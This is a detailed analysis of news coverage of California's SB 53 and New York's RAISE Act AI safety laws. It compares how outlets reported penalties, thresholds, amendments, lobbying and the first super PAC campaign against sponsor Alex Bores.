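KQED's headline, which called the bill "tailored" to the industry, was the more pointed of the two, but the article did little to support it. It described no amendment that a company had sought, and its closest evidence was a remark by Jack Clark of Anthropic that the company had worked with Wiener to "bring industry to the table". Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) also said Wiener had tailored the law, but to win Newsom's support. The two explanations are compatible, because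 Newsom had sided with much of the industry in 2024. Bloomberg Law's is easier to defend, since Wiener needed Newsom's signature and had amended the bill after the governor's working group reported.

*Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, from Industry Insider, a site for companies that sell technology to government, emphasized the conflict more but offered less evidence for it. It described a "last-ditch counteroffensive" and a "massive outpouring" of lobbying money late in the session, but gave no lobbying figure, and the millions it mentioned had gone to super PACs. It also listed Meta among the bill's most vocal opponents without quoting the company's friendlier statement.

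### What companies and critics said

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all welcomed the law after Newsom signed it, which made the industry look more supportive than it had been while the bill was in the legislature. KQED wrote that "other AI developers got behind Wiener's effort" this time, but its only example was Meta's statement. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) quoted welcoming statements from Meta and OpenAI, then noted, citing Politico, that neither company had openly championed the bill.

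OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Lehane had asked Newsom for harmonization in August, so the company was praising the law for the feature it cared about most. Newsom was more cautious in his signing message, which Axios quoted. He wrote that if Washington adopted standards at least as strong as California's, "subsequent action will be necessary" to align the two. Axios did not carry OpenAI's statement, and the reporters who did left out that part of Newsom's message, so readers of any one story could not compare them.

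The statement also included the condition "if implemented correctly". SiliconANGLE's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025) kept it, but Lima-Strong left it out.

Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, was the opponent reporters quoted most. He made the patchwork argument and warned that the law could squeeze out start-ups. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025), in Fortune, quoted both points, followed by a reply from Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project that the law applies only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. Lima-Strong printed no reply, which left readers less able to test the claim about start-ups, but gave a fairer picture of McCune by including his concession that SB 53 contains "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups, which Nolan left out.

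Other opponents got less space. KQED closed with the head of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, who promised to work with the governor so that new laws would not impose "undue burdens" but made no specific complaint about SB 53. Gutierrez ended with the Chamber of Progress's argument that the law makes developers spend time on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms. StateScoop's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI bill* (2025) gave unnamed critics one sentence.

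Of the eleven reports, only Nolan's included someone who thought the law too weak. Miles Brundage called it "a step forward" but wanted more real transparency and technically robust evaluations by outsiders, and he thought the penalties weak compared with those in the European Union's AI Act. None of the eleven reporters mentioned that legislators had removed independent audits from the bill a few weeks earlier. Most of their readers would have thought the only open question was whether the law was too strict.

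Again, only some reporters disclosed the interests of the people they quoted. Courthouse News Service took both of its outside quotes from the Secure AI Project and did not say that the group had sponsored the bill. Lima-Strong quoted Encode without mentioning that it was also a sponsor. Nolan identified both groups as co-sponsors.

The table covers the eleven reports. The last column gives the first mention of anyone opposed to SB 53 or to state AI laws generally, excluding opponents of SB 1047.

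| Report | Opening claim | First harm named | Quoted on the law | First opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | One of the strongest sets of rules in the country | Unspecified | Wiener, Consumer Technology Association | Fifth of eight paragraphs |
| Associated Press | The law aims to prevent catastrophic misuse | Bioweapon | Newsom, Wiener, Anthropic | Eighth of 15 paragraphs, unnamed |
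| KQED | Large developers must disclose safety measures | "Catastrophic events" | Newsom, Wiener, Anthropic, Meta, Encode, a coalition of advocacy groups, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Second-last paragraph |
| Gutierrez | New transparency measures for large companies | Cyberattacks | Newsom, Wiener, Chamber of Progress | Second-last paragraph |
| StateScoop | New transparency requirements and safeguards | Public safety issues | Newsom, Wiener | Fifth of eight paragraphs, unnamed |
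| Lima-Strong | The end of a tumultuous year of negotiations | Unspecified | Newsom, Wiener, Encode, Tech Oversight California, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | Third-last paragraph |
| Nolan | A significant step towards regulating AI | "Catastrophic risks" | Newsom, Encode, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Brundage, Andreessen Horowitz, Secure AI Project | Fourth-last paragraph |
| Axios | Transparency measures for frontier companies | Unspecified | Newsom, Wiener, Anthropic | Near the top: the Trump administration and Republicans |
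| Courthouse News Service | Guardrails on AI development | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Newsom, Wiener, Secure AI Project | None |
| SiliconANGLE | Developers must meet state safety standards | Unspecified | Newsom, Wiener, OpenAI, Anthropic | Third paragraph, unnamed |
| Industry Insider | Large companies spent millions fighting the bill | Unspecified | Newsom, Andreessen Horowitz | First paragraph |

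None of these reporters quoted a Republican's opinion of SB 53. The Associated Press and Axios mentioned, as background, that the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Readers saw a conflict between California and part of the technology industry, or between state and federal government. That fits Bennett's indexing hypothesis, since the politicians who decided whether the bill became law were nearly all Democrats and national Republicans had not yet targeted it.

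### How far reporters relied on the governor's office

The phrase "commonsense guardrails" appears twice in the governor's release, once in his office's description of the law and once in a quotation from Wiener. Seven of the eleven reports used "commonsense" in some form, but all seven put it in quotation marks or made clear that it was the supporters' word rather than their own. Datamation's *Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California’s First AI Safety Regulations* (2025) put the phrase in its subheading but credited it to Newsom.

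The outlets relied more on the release for how they framed their stories. Seven of the eleven quoted the same statement by Newsom, that California can protect its communities while its AI industry thrives and that the law "strikes that balance". The Hill quoted it as well. In the statement, Newsom presents safety and growth as competing aims and himself as taking a sensible middle position. StateScoop named no speakers except Newsom and Wiener, and took both men's quotes from the release. The Times used a quote from Wiener that was not in the release, in which he said that people often wrongly set innovation and safety against each other.

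Some reporters also repeated the release's claim that California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies worldwide. Nolan and StateScoop gave no source for the figure, and Nolan used it to argue that SB 53 would have a global reach. Courthouse News Service credited the governor's office, and SiliconANGLE traced the number to a Forbes list. The figure had little to do with the law, because the law's thresholds exclude nearly all of those companies. Any global effects would come from the few that remain.

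The claim that SB 53 was the first law of its kind is more defensible. Tech Brew's *What California’s landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025) stated the claim precisely, calling SB 53 the first US law specifically aimed at the catastrophic risks of frontier models. SiliconANGLE pointed out that other states had already passed laws on other uses of AI.

The governor's release did not mention his veto of SB 1047. Ten of the eleven reporters added it, and only the syndicated version of the Times story left it out. This was useful independent work, but their explanations of the veto varied. Industry Insider wrote that Newsom had found the 2024 bill "too broad to be effective", although one of his main complaints was that it covered only the largest models. StateScoop wrote that he had feared driving talent and investment out of the state, which was closer to the industry's argument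 than to the main objections in his veto message.

Lima-Strong correctly reported the complaint about large models. That complaint was the most awkward one for Newsom in September 2025, because SB 53 took a similar approach. None of the reporters asked him why that approach was now acceptable. He might have had a good answer, for example that a disclosure law does less damage if its threshold is wrong.

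None of the eleven stories mentioned Newsom's presidential prospects either, though many people expected him to run in 2028. The Associated Press came closest, noting that he had recently criticized federal inaction on AI in a conversation with former President Bill Clinton. Only Politico brought up ambition, and it was referring to Wiener. Its opening, as relayed in GigaLaw's *California Law Requires AI Companies to Disclose Safety Protocols*, called him "ambitious" and described the signature as the end of "a lobbying battle". Leaving out the presidential race kept most stories from adopting the strategy frame, but it also left readers without one possible reason for Newsom to want a law he could present as a national model.

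### The $10 million penalty and other errors

Only two of the eleven reports gave the size of the penalties. The Associated Press reported "a fine of $1 million per violation" without saying that this is the maximum. Gutierrez wrote that penalties go "up to $1 million" but did not say that the limit applies to each violation. Nolan, like the governor's release, mentioned penalties without giving an amount. The other eight reports did not mention penalties.

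None of the eleven explained that the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. This omission probably misled more readers than any wrong figure.

The wrong figure was $10 million, the maximum fine in an earlier version of the bill. Ticong had used it in early September. After the signing, *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer from the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Australia, still listed fines of up to US$10 million for repeated violations.

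The Centre also wrote incorrectly in the explainer that the attorney general would be able to redefine "large developer" by regulation, a power legislators had removed too. Yet it gave the correct revenue threshold of $500 million, which legislators had raised from $100 million in the late amendments, according to Transformer. The Centre seems to have combined provisions from at least two versions of the bill. It also wrote that companies' incident reports would be disclosed to the public, but the state keeps them confidential.

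Industry Insider wrote that SB 53 applies to companies with more than $100 million invested in a model as well as $500 million in revenue, but the enacted law has no investment test. The $100 million figure could be left over from the bill's old revenue threshold or from SB 1047's threshold for training costs.

SiliconANGLE made a larger error in its first sentence, which said that developers must meet "state-mandated safety standards". Under the law, each company writes its own framework, and there is no state standard for how safe a model must be. Further down, the article quoted Clark, who correctly praised the law for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates".

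Several reporters overstated the whistleblower protections, as KQED had done earlier in the month. Nolan wrote that the law lets "engineers and other employees" raise concerns without risking their careers, and the Associated Press referred to protections for "AI workers". An engineer who does no safety work could rely on either description and speak up, mistakenly believing that SB 53 protected them.

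On 1 October, Mousicos (2025) wrote in *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* that the law had already taken effect, although it would not do so for another three months. Most of the eleven reports gave no start date, and only those from StateScoop and Courthouse News Service said that the law would start in January.

### SB 53 in 2026

By September 2026, nine months after it took effect, SB 53 had become background in news coverage. Newsom signed two more AI bills that month, and CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gave SB 53 one paragraph near the end. That paragraph was more careful than many of the stories published when Newsom signed SB 53. It said the law requires "certain developers" to report "specified" incidents and protect whistleblowers who report serious risks. These qualifiers correct the impression that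 the law covers every AI company and every accident.

The new laws deal with audits, the "verify" part of "trust but verify", which legislators had removed from SB 53. According to CBS News, Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the second bill, told CBS News that the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework". The phrase also fairly describes SB 53, but CBS News did not connect it to the summary of SB 53 in the same article or mention that SB 53 had once contained an audit requirement.

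CBS News also said in its headline that the laws were "requiring" audits, but its article described a system for auditing and rules for the auditors. The article identified no company that would have to hire an auditor. If no company had to, California still lacked the compulsory check that legislators had dropped in 2025, and the headline would leave readers believing the state had one.

As on signing day, CBS News relied on officials. It quoted the governor and the two bills' authors, but no company, critic or outside expert. In 2025 Newsom had talked about balance and a thriving industry, but now he called for federal rules to "match the urgency of this moment". CBS News did not point out this shift or ask what had caused it. Its paragraph on SB 53 described what the law requires but did not say whether companies had complied.

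## How Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act were reported

California's legislators weakened SB 53 before they voted on it, so Newsom signed the text that later took effect. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 as the legislature had passed it in June. Its sponsors had already agreed to replace most of it in the new year, an arrangement known in Albany as a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, but most reporters had already described its terms as law in December.

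### The campaign over the June bill

The state Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 12 June, and the first reports were dry. In *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Andrews described the fines, the harm threshold and both sides' arguments. She quoted Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, who said the bill required less of companies than they had already voluntarily promised. She also quoted the AI Alliance, noting that its members include IBM, Meta and Oracle. The Alliance argued that developers cannot foresee every harm and would probably keep advanced models out of New York. eWeek reported that companies would have to inform consumers of security incidents, but the bill required companies to report them to the state.

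Later stories were mostly about lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) reported on 23 June that industry groups wanted a veto, and already suggested that Hochul might negotiate changes instead. NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* made the patchwork argument and also argued that the bill would punish developers for criminals' misuse of their tools and might violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator as backers of a "lobbying blitz". Pluribus News' *Lobbying push reheats as AI bill heads to Hochul* compared the dispute to the previous year's fight in California.

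In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and had spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The group's Google ads about the RAISE Act had appeared more than six million times since late June. Transformer took these figures from state disclosures and advertising records, which other reporters could check.

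Bores used the strongest language in the article, comparing the bill's opponents to the tobacco and oil industries and accusing them of trying to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". The network did not respond to Transformer, so its side appeared only through its advertisements, although Transformer also quoted a letter from the Chamber of Progress and linked to an op-ed Bores had written for the publication. The article reported that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill, without naming the pollster or giving the poll question. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) later repeated the figure, also without these details.

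### The parents' letter

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, had presented the bill as a child safety measure from the start. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) asked parents whether they would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. On 12 December more than 150 parents made a similar case in a letter to Hochul, which the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2025) published. They wrote that some of them had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, and asked her to sign the bill as passed.

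The parents described much of the bill correctly, including that it applied only to the largest developers. But they gave "an AI model that encourages self-harm in minors" as an example of a failure that would oblige a company to hold back a system. The bill's threshold for banning a release was mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, which a chatbot that harmed one child would not have met. The letter made the bill sound closer to ordinary families' worries than it was. Newsom's office had done much the same by promoting SB 53 as a law on "online safety".

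Three days later, Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2025) collected the coverage and quoted the opening of Hayden Field's story in The Verge. Field reported that the parents wanted Hochul to sign the bill "without changes" and explained that it was about safety plans and incident reports. That was a fair account of the request, but by then Hochul had already sent legislators a complete rewrite.

### The rewrite and what legislators won back

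The legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until 9 December, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. That week, Lapowsky reported in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul had proposed replacing the bill's whole text with SB 53's, with minimal changes. Lapowsky relied on two anonymous sources who had seen the governor's edits. Everything she quoted from them favoured the stronger bill, including one source's "gut reaction" that a super PAC had scared Hochul. But her comparison of the two texts didn't depend on their opinions. She explained that the proposal dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, exempted rich start-ups with little revenue, and delayed incident reports until after harm had occurred.

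Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) confirmed the rewrite with its own sources on 11 December and credited Transformer. Reporters disagreed about Hochul's deadline. Lapowsky reported it as 20 December. Dayen wrote in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, that the negotiations would end on 19 December but that she could sign until the end of the year.

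The fullest account of the bargaining is *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), in City & State, a magazine about New York politics. It reports that Hochul opened with a text nearly identical to SB 53 and treated it as her best offer. Legislators refused to weaken the bill that much, and the talks seemed stuck until both sides agreed to keep California's text as the base and strengthen parts of it.

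The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Hochul had proposed replacing with California's 15 days. Developers would have to report an incident once they reasonably believed it had occurred. They would also have to describe their safety measures in "detail" and explain how they "handle" risks instead of how they "approach" them. A new state office would oversee them. Legislators also secured a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, whereas Hochul's draft had capped every fine at $1 million.

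They failed to save the release ban or the test based on computing costs. City & State pointed out that without the cost test, the law would not cover some Chinese developers, or well-funded companies with little revenue. Lapowsky had noted that the bill also lost its provision on models made by distillation, which legislators had aimed at companies such as China's DeepSeek.

| | Bill passed in June and signed on 19 December 2025 | Terms agreed in December 2025 | Amendment signed on 27 March 2026 |
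|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm threshold | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Not given in the sponsors' announcement | 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
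| What must be reported | Events showing a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody is hurt | Critical safety incidents, including suspected ones | Mainly incidents that have already caused harm |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New oversight office | None | In the Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers' fees | In the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
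| Start date | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

### "Watered down" and "nation-leading"

City & State called the rules "watered down" compared with the June bill, and Route Fifty ran the article for a national readership as *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The trade site CIO Dive quoted Hochul calling the act a "nation-leading approach to AI safety", a comparison with other states' laws. Only California had a similar law, so New York needed to go just slightly further than California to lead the nation.

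"Watered down" is easy to defend because the agreement cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, removed the only provision that could stop a company from releasing a model, and applied the heaviest duties to fewer companies. The headline also mentioned the legislators' gains, so it wasn't one-sided.

But City & State probably overrated the biggest gain, the return of the 72-hour deadline, which it called a "significant reversal". It wrote that the June bill had gone only "a little further" on what companies must report. The San Francisco Public Press looked at the definitions and reached a much harsher conclusion. Under the amendment, as in California, a company must report the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured. The June bill had no such condition. New York's deadline is five times shorter than California's, but for a theft, both begin only after someone has been harmed.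 A spokesman for Gounardes told the paper that the senator had deliberately written the June provision to close this loophole.

The paper went too far in the other direction when it called the two states' laws nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect. It reported that about 95 percent of the provisions it considered industry-friendly matched California's text, but its long article never mentioned the new office, which California's law lacks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. Another law firm's notice, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), described some of the act's provisions as a "marked departure" from California's. New York's law could become considerably stricter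 than SB 53 in practice, depending on how actively the department uses its powers.

Hochul's change to the fines weakened the bill, but her change to the harm threshold strengthened it. The threshold fell from 100 people to 50, so a smaller disaster now counts as catastrophic. This is less useful than it sounds, because the threshold no longer triggers a ban on release, but it complicates the claim that Hochul only weakened the bill. City & State and Axios mentioned neither number when she signed it. The San Francisco Public Press gave the new number but didn't say that the old one was higher.

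### Which text Hochul signed

The signing was hard to report because the bill on the governor's desk differed from the law described in the announcements. Lawyers at Alston & Bird noted after the signing that the final version had "not yet been released". Reporters had to describe the agreement from press releases, interviews and each other's stories.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, cited the June bill by number but listed the new office, the developers' fees and the $3 million fine, none of which were in that bill. They did not mention that the legislature still had to pass these provisions. Hochul was more candid in her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quoted. She wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to change it. She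 called the changes "clarifications", but the San Francisco Public Press measured the amendment at 455 lines, more than twice the length of the law it replaced.

City & State came closest that day to explaining the situation, reporting that the law "will be substantially rewritten next year", but in the same sentence it called the negotiated terms "the version signed on Friday". Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) referred to a "revised bill agreed to Friday" but gave the June bill's number for the legislation Hochul had signed. It also said developers "will be liable" for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enable. Neither the June bill nor the revised one created that kind of liability, though the state could fine a company for breaking the act's own rules.

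Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* and Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* all presented the agreed fines and the new office as the law's current contents. Engadget contrasted the June fines with those in "Hochul's version". Andrews' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* carefully compared the June and December terms but called the December terms the "final text approved by Hochul", although there was no final text yet. It also wrongly placed the new office in the "Department of Finance", as City & State had.

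CIO Dive described the RAISE Act using provisions that never appeared together in any single version. As in the June bill, the article's list of reportable incidents included the theft of a model and a critical failure of technical controls, without requiring that anyone be hurt. But the penalties it gave, $1 million and $3 million, came from the December agreement.

Another mistake spread between outlets or came from a shared source. Axios wrote that the act requires incident reports for "both big and small models", and the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* used nearly the same phrase. The act covers only frontier models. The confusion probably arose because smaller companies must also report incidents if they train such a model. The Enterprise also wrote that fines were "now in place", but they were due to start a year later under the agreement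 and three months later under the text Hochul had signed.

In January, lawyers clarified that the enacted law did not yet include the promised changes. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained that the statute "as literally enacted" still used computing costs to define covered developers, and that the article's own analysis described the promised amendment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* also warned that the revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. Most of the December stories omitted this point, which they could have made in one sentence. Without it, readers had no reason to watch the legislature in January, or to think that a much stronger law would take effect if the deal collapsed.

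### Defiance, donations and a stack of bills

Several reporters treated Hochul's signature as a response to Trump's executive order of the previous week. CIO Dive called it a "shot across the bow". eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) called it "defiant" and predicted an "epic legal showdown". Hochul encouraged this reading by writing on X that she cared about protecting people from AI and the federal government did not. She took a real risk in signing. But she had sent her rewrite to the legislature two days before the order, and it moved the bill towards what the industry wanted, so readers who learned only of her defiance would have misjudged the negotiation.

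eWeek's article also shows how easily the same fact can serve two frames. It described penalties of $1 million and $3 million as "the real shock", then, a few paragraphs later, presented Hochul's proposed $1 million maximum as a substantial weakening of the bill.

Dayen framed the rewrite as a concession to industry. He opened with the fundraisers that technology interests had held for Hochul, naming the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC. He also reported that supporters of the bill had held a fundraiser for her, which Lapowsky put at $250,000 and said Bores had hosted. Because Hochul received money from both sides, the donations are weak evidence for why she chose one of them. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions.

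Dayen wrote that Tech:NYC had wanted the bill to resemble California's law more closely and that Hochul's proposal "does exactly this". But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's and that Hochul had gone further than the group asked. If they were right, she was not simply adopting a lobbyist's request. She may have cared more about matching California than about any particular clause, and Gounardes later told the San Francisco Public Press that her office had insisted on California's approach. He also described "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks. His account is better evidence of industry influence than the timing of a fundraiser, though he was a party to the dispute and could speak only for his own side.

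The framing of the changes as a concession also crossed party lines. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* gave two Democrats ample space to criticize a Democratic governor, and described the bill as "severely watered down" in its own voice. It also printed Bores's claim that AI "oligarchs" had already bought the White House. In The Verge, *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that universities had joined technology companies in an advertising campaign against the bill. Field estimated that the campaign cost $17,000 to $25,000 and reached perhaps more than two million people. She was careful to write that Hochul had signed "a version" of the bill.

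Others, such as Andrews and Axios, emphasized the law's alignment with California. Pluribus News' *Hochul signs AI safety bill* reported an agreement to "narrow the measure's scope", which is accurate and neutral. Hochul said the law created a "unified benchmark" with California and criticized the federal government for lagging behind. Axios, Andrews, CIO Dive, Government Technology and eWeek all quoted that sentence.

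New York's general news outlets covered the RAISE Act as one of dozens of bills. *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025), a public radio story that WAMC and WSKG both carried, began with cameras in state prisons. Hochul had signed 73 bills and vetoed 49 as the week ended. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise placed the RAISE Act between a rule on gas connections and a bill on domestic violence programmes in hospitals. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025), a similar roundup, portrayed her as balancing the interests of labour unions and business.

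The WAMC story was better than its low billing suggests. It explained what chapter amendments are, gave an example of the danger (an AI model that helps someone develop nuclear weapons) and said directly that lobbyists had asked Hochul to remove the release ban and that she had agreed. It also reported that Hochul had cut back a prison oversight bill in the same way that week, which reporters who followed only AI tended to miss. The Legal Aid Society called that bill "watered-down" too. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* had explained in June that New York governors use chapter amendments for anything from technical corrections to major dilution. It was normal for a governor to rewrite a bill in December, though the industry campaign was unusual.

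| Report of the signing | Said that legislators still had to pass the changes | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| City & State | Partly | What the sponsors lost and won back |
| WAMC | No, but explained chapter amendments | Year-end stack of bills |
| Adirondack Daily Enterprise | No | Year-end stack of bills |
| Axios | No | States acting while Congress does not |
| Andrews | No | Alignment with California |
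| Engadget | No | Lower penalties |
| Government Technology | No | New duties and oversight office |
| CIO Dive | No | Defiance of Trump's order |
| eWeek | No | Defiance of Trump's order |

### What companies and sponsors said

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signing in comments to The New York Times. Andrews relayed the comments and wrote that the companies "expressed support for the RAISE Act", but by her own account they had praised the fact that two large states would have similar laws. That similarity came from Hochul's rewrite, so their comments did not endorse the bill the legislature had passed.

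OpenAI's Chris Lehane told the Times that a federal standard would still be best but that the combination of New York and California was "a big step in the right direction". WAMC also quoted him on a "national standard". Neither Andrews nor WAMC mentioned that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding a super PAC that had campaigned against the bill. Lapowsky and Fox News had reported the funding earlier in the month. Brockman gave as an individual, but mentioning his funding would have helped readers weigh the favorable quote from his company.

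Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and called alignment with California a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Before the signing, Fox News had introduced Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, as one of "some tech experts" who thought that matching California's law would create a de facto national standard. Samuels leads an industry group that had lobbied on the bill, and the San Francisco Public Press later reported that she had helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco.

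The sponsors' tone changed quickly. While the rewrite was still an offer, Gounardes wrote on X that New York could lead or "cave to the pressure" of the industry, and Fox News quoted the post. After the deal, he told City & State that New York had "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said in a press statement that they had defeated "AI oligarchs". Axios ended its article with a quote from Bores, and Government Technology ended with similar quotes from both men. Neither sponsor admitted a loss in the announcement, so reporters who took their quotes from it had no such admission to use.

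In January, Gounardes was more open with the San Francisco Public Press. He said he was happy with the result but would try to repair the reporting rules later. The paper pointed out that the sponsors had celebrated in December without mentioning the amendment. That criticism was fair, but the sponsors had a reasonable defence for accepting the deal. City & State had described Hochul as treating her first offer as final, and they still got more from her than California's law contained.

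### The amendment and the registration portal

Gounardes introduced the amendment in the Senate on 8 January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The Senate passed it 58–1 on 28 January, and the Assembly followed on 11 March. Shortly before the Assembly's vote, the San Francisco Public Press published an investigation warning that the original act would take effect unless Hochul signed the amendment before 19 March. The article is the most detailed account of what the legislature was about to give up, but it reported that both chambers still had to vote when the Senate had already done so.

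The wiki's dates suggest that the state missed the deadline. *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives the June bill's start date as 90 days after signature, which fell on 19 March. The legislature delivered the amendment to Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it a week later. If these dates are right, the stronger June bill, with its release ban and $30 million fines, may briefly have been in force, though this would have made little practical difference.

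Law firms and regulatory news services covered the amendment promptly. General news reports are harder to find, though some may exist. The specialists differed on whether the amendment expanded or narrowed the law. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), published on the day of the signature, emphasized new reporting and registration duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reported that the amendment narrowed the group of companies with the heaviest obligations. Both descriptions are accurate, but MLex's headline omits the narrowing, which was the larger change. Davis Polk (2026) introduced the final version with Hochul's phrase about a "strong and sensible standard", which she had used to announce the law in December, before it existed in that form.

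National technology sites, public radio and local newspapers covered the politicians' celebratory announcements in December. Publications for readers who had to comply with the law provided most of the coverage of the vote that enacted the terms. An editor could defend that choice, since the March amendment contained few surprises for anyone who had read about the deal. But editors who had reported the deal as finished in December had also left themselves nothing new to report in March.

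The state planned to open a registration portal for developers in November 2026, two months before the law takes effect. Registration had received much less attention than the 72-hour deadline. Bloomberg Law's signing-day story mentioned that developers would have to register and pay a fee, and MLex led its March summary with registration. Axios, City & State and Andrews left it out of their reports on the signing. The portal will be the first practical test of the revenue threshold, because companies will have to decide whether they count as large frontier developers.

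## How the super PAC's first attack on Alex Bores was reported

On 17 November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding on the RAISE Act, CNBC reported that a super PAC called Leading the Future would try to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, had entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, the month before. Reporters covered the announcement mainly as a contest between a rich industry and a defiant candidate. Within days, some suggested that the attack had helped him, although they had very little evidence.

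### Who paid for Leading the Future

CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy* reported that the group launched on 25 August. The group's press release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), announced more than $100 million in commitments. The supporters it named included Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Lonsdale co-founded the data company Palantir. The group planned a network of super PACs and issue-advocacy nonprofits, starting in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

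Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) explained in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that the group was copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in a California Senate primary. Josh Vlasto, one of the new group's two leaders, was also Fairshake's spokesman and had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, ran a Republican consulting firm. They promised to support candidates of both parties.

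The super PAC's leaders developed their case for a single national framework over the autumn. In its launch release, the group described a policy agenda "at the federal and state levels" and promised to oppose policies that would "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States. The leaders argued against a patchwork of state laws in a separate statement to the Wall Street Journal, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted. In October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that an offshoot called Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. In its November statement on Bores, the group said that America needed "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework for AI".

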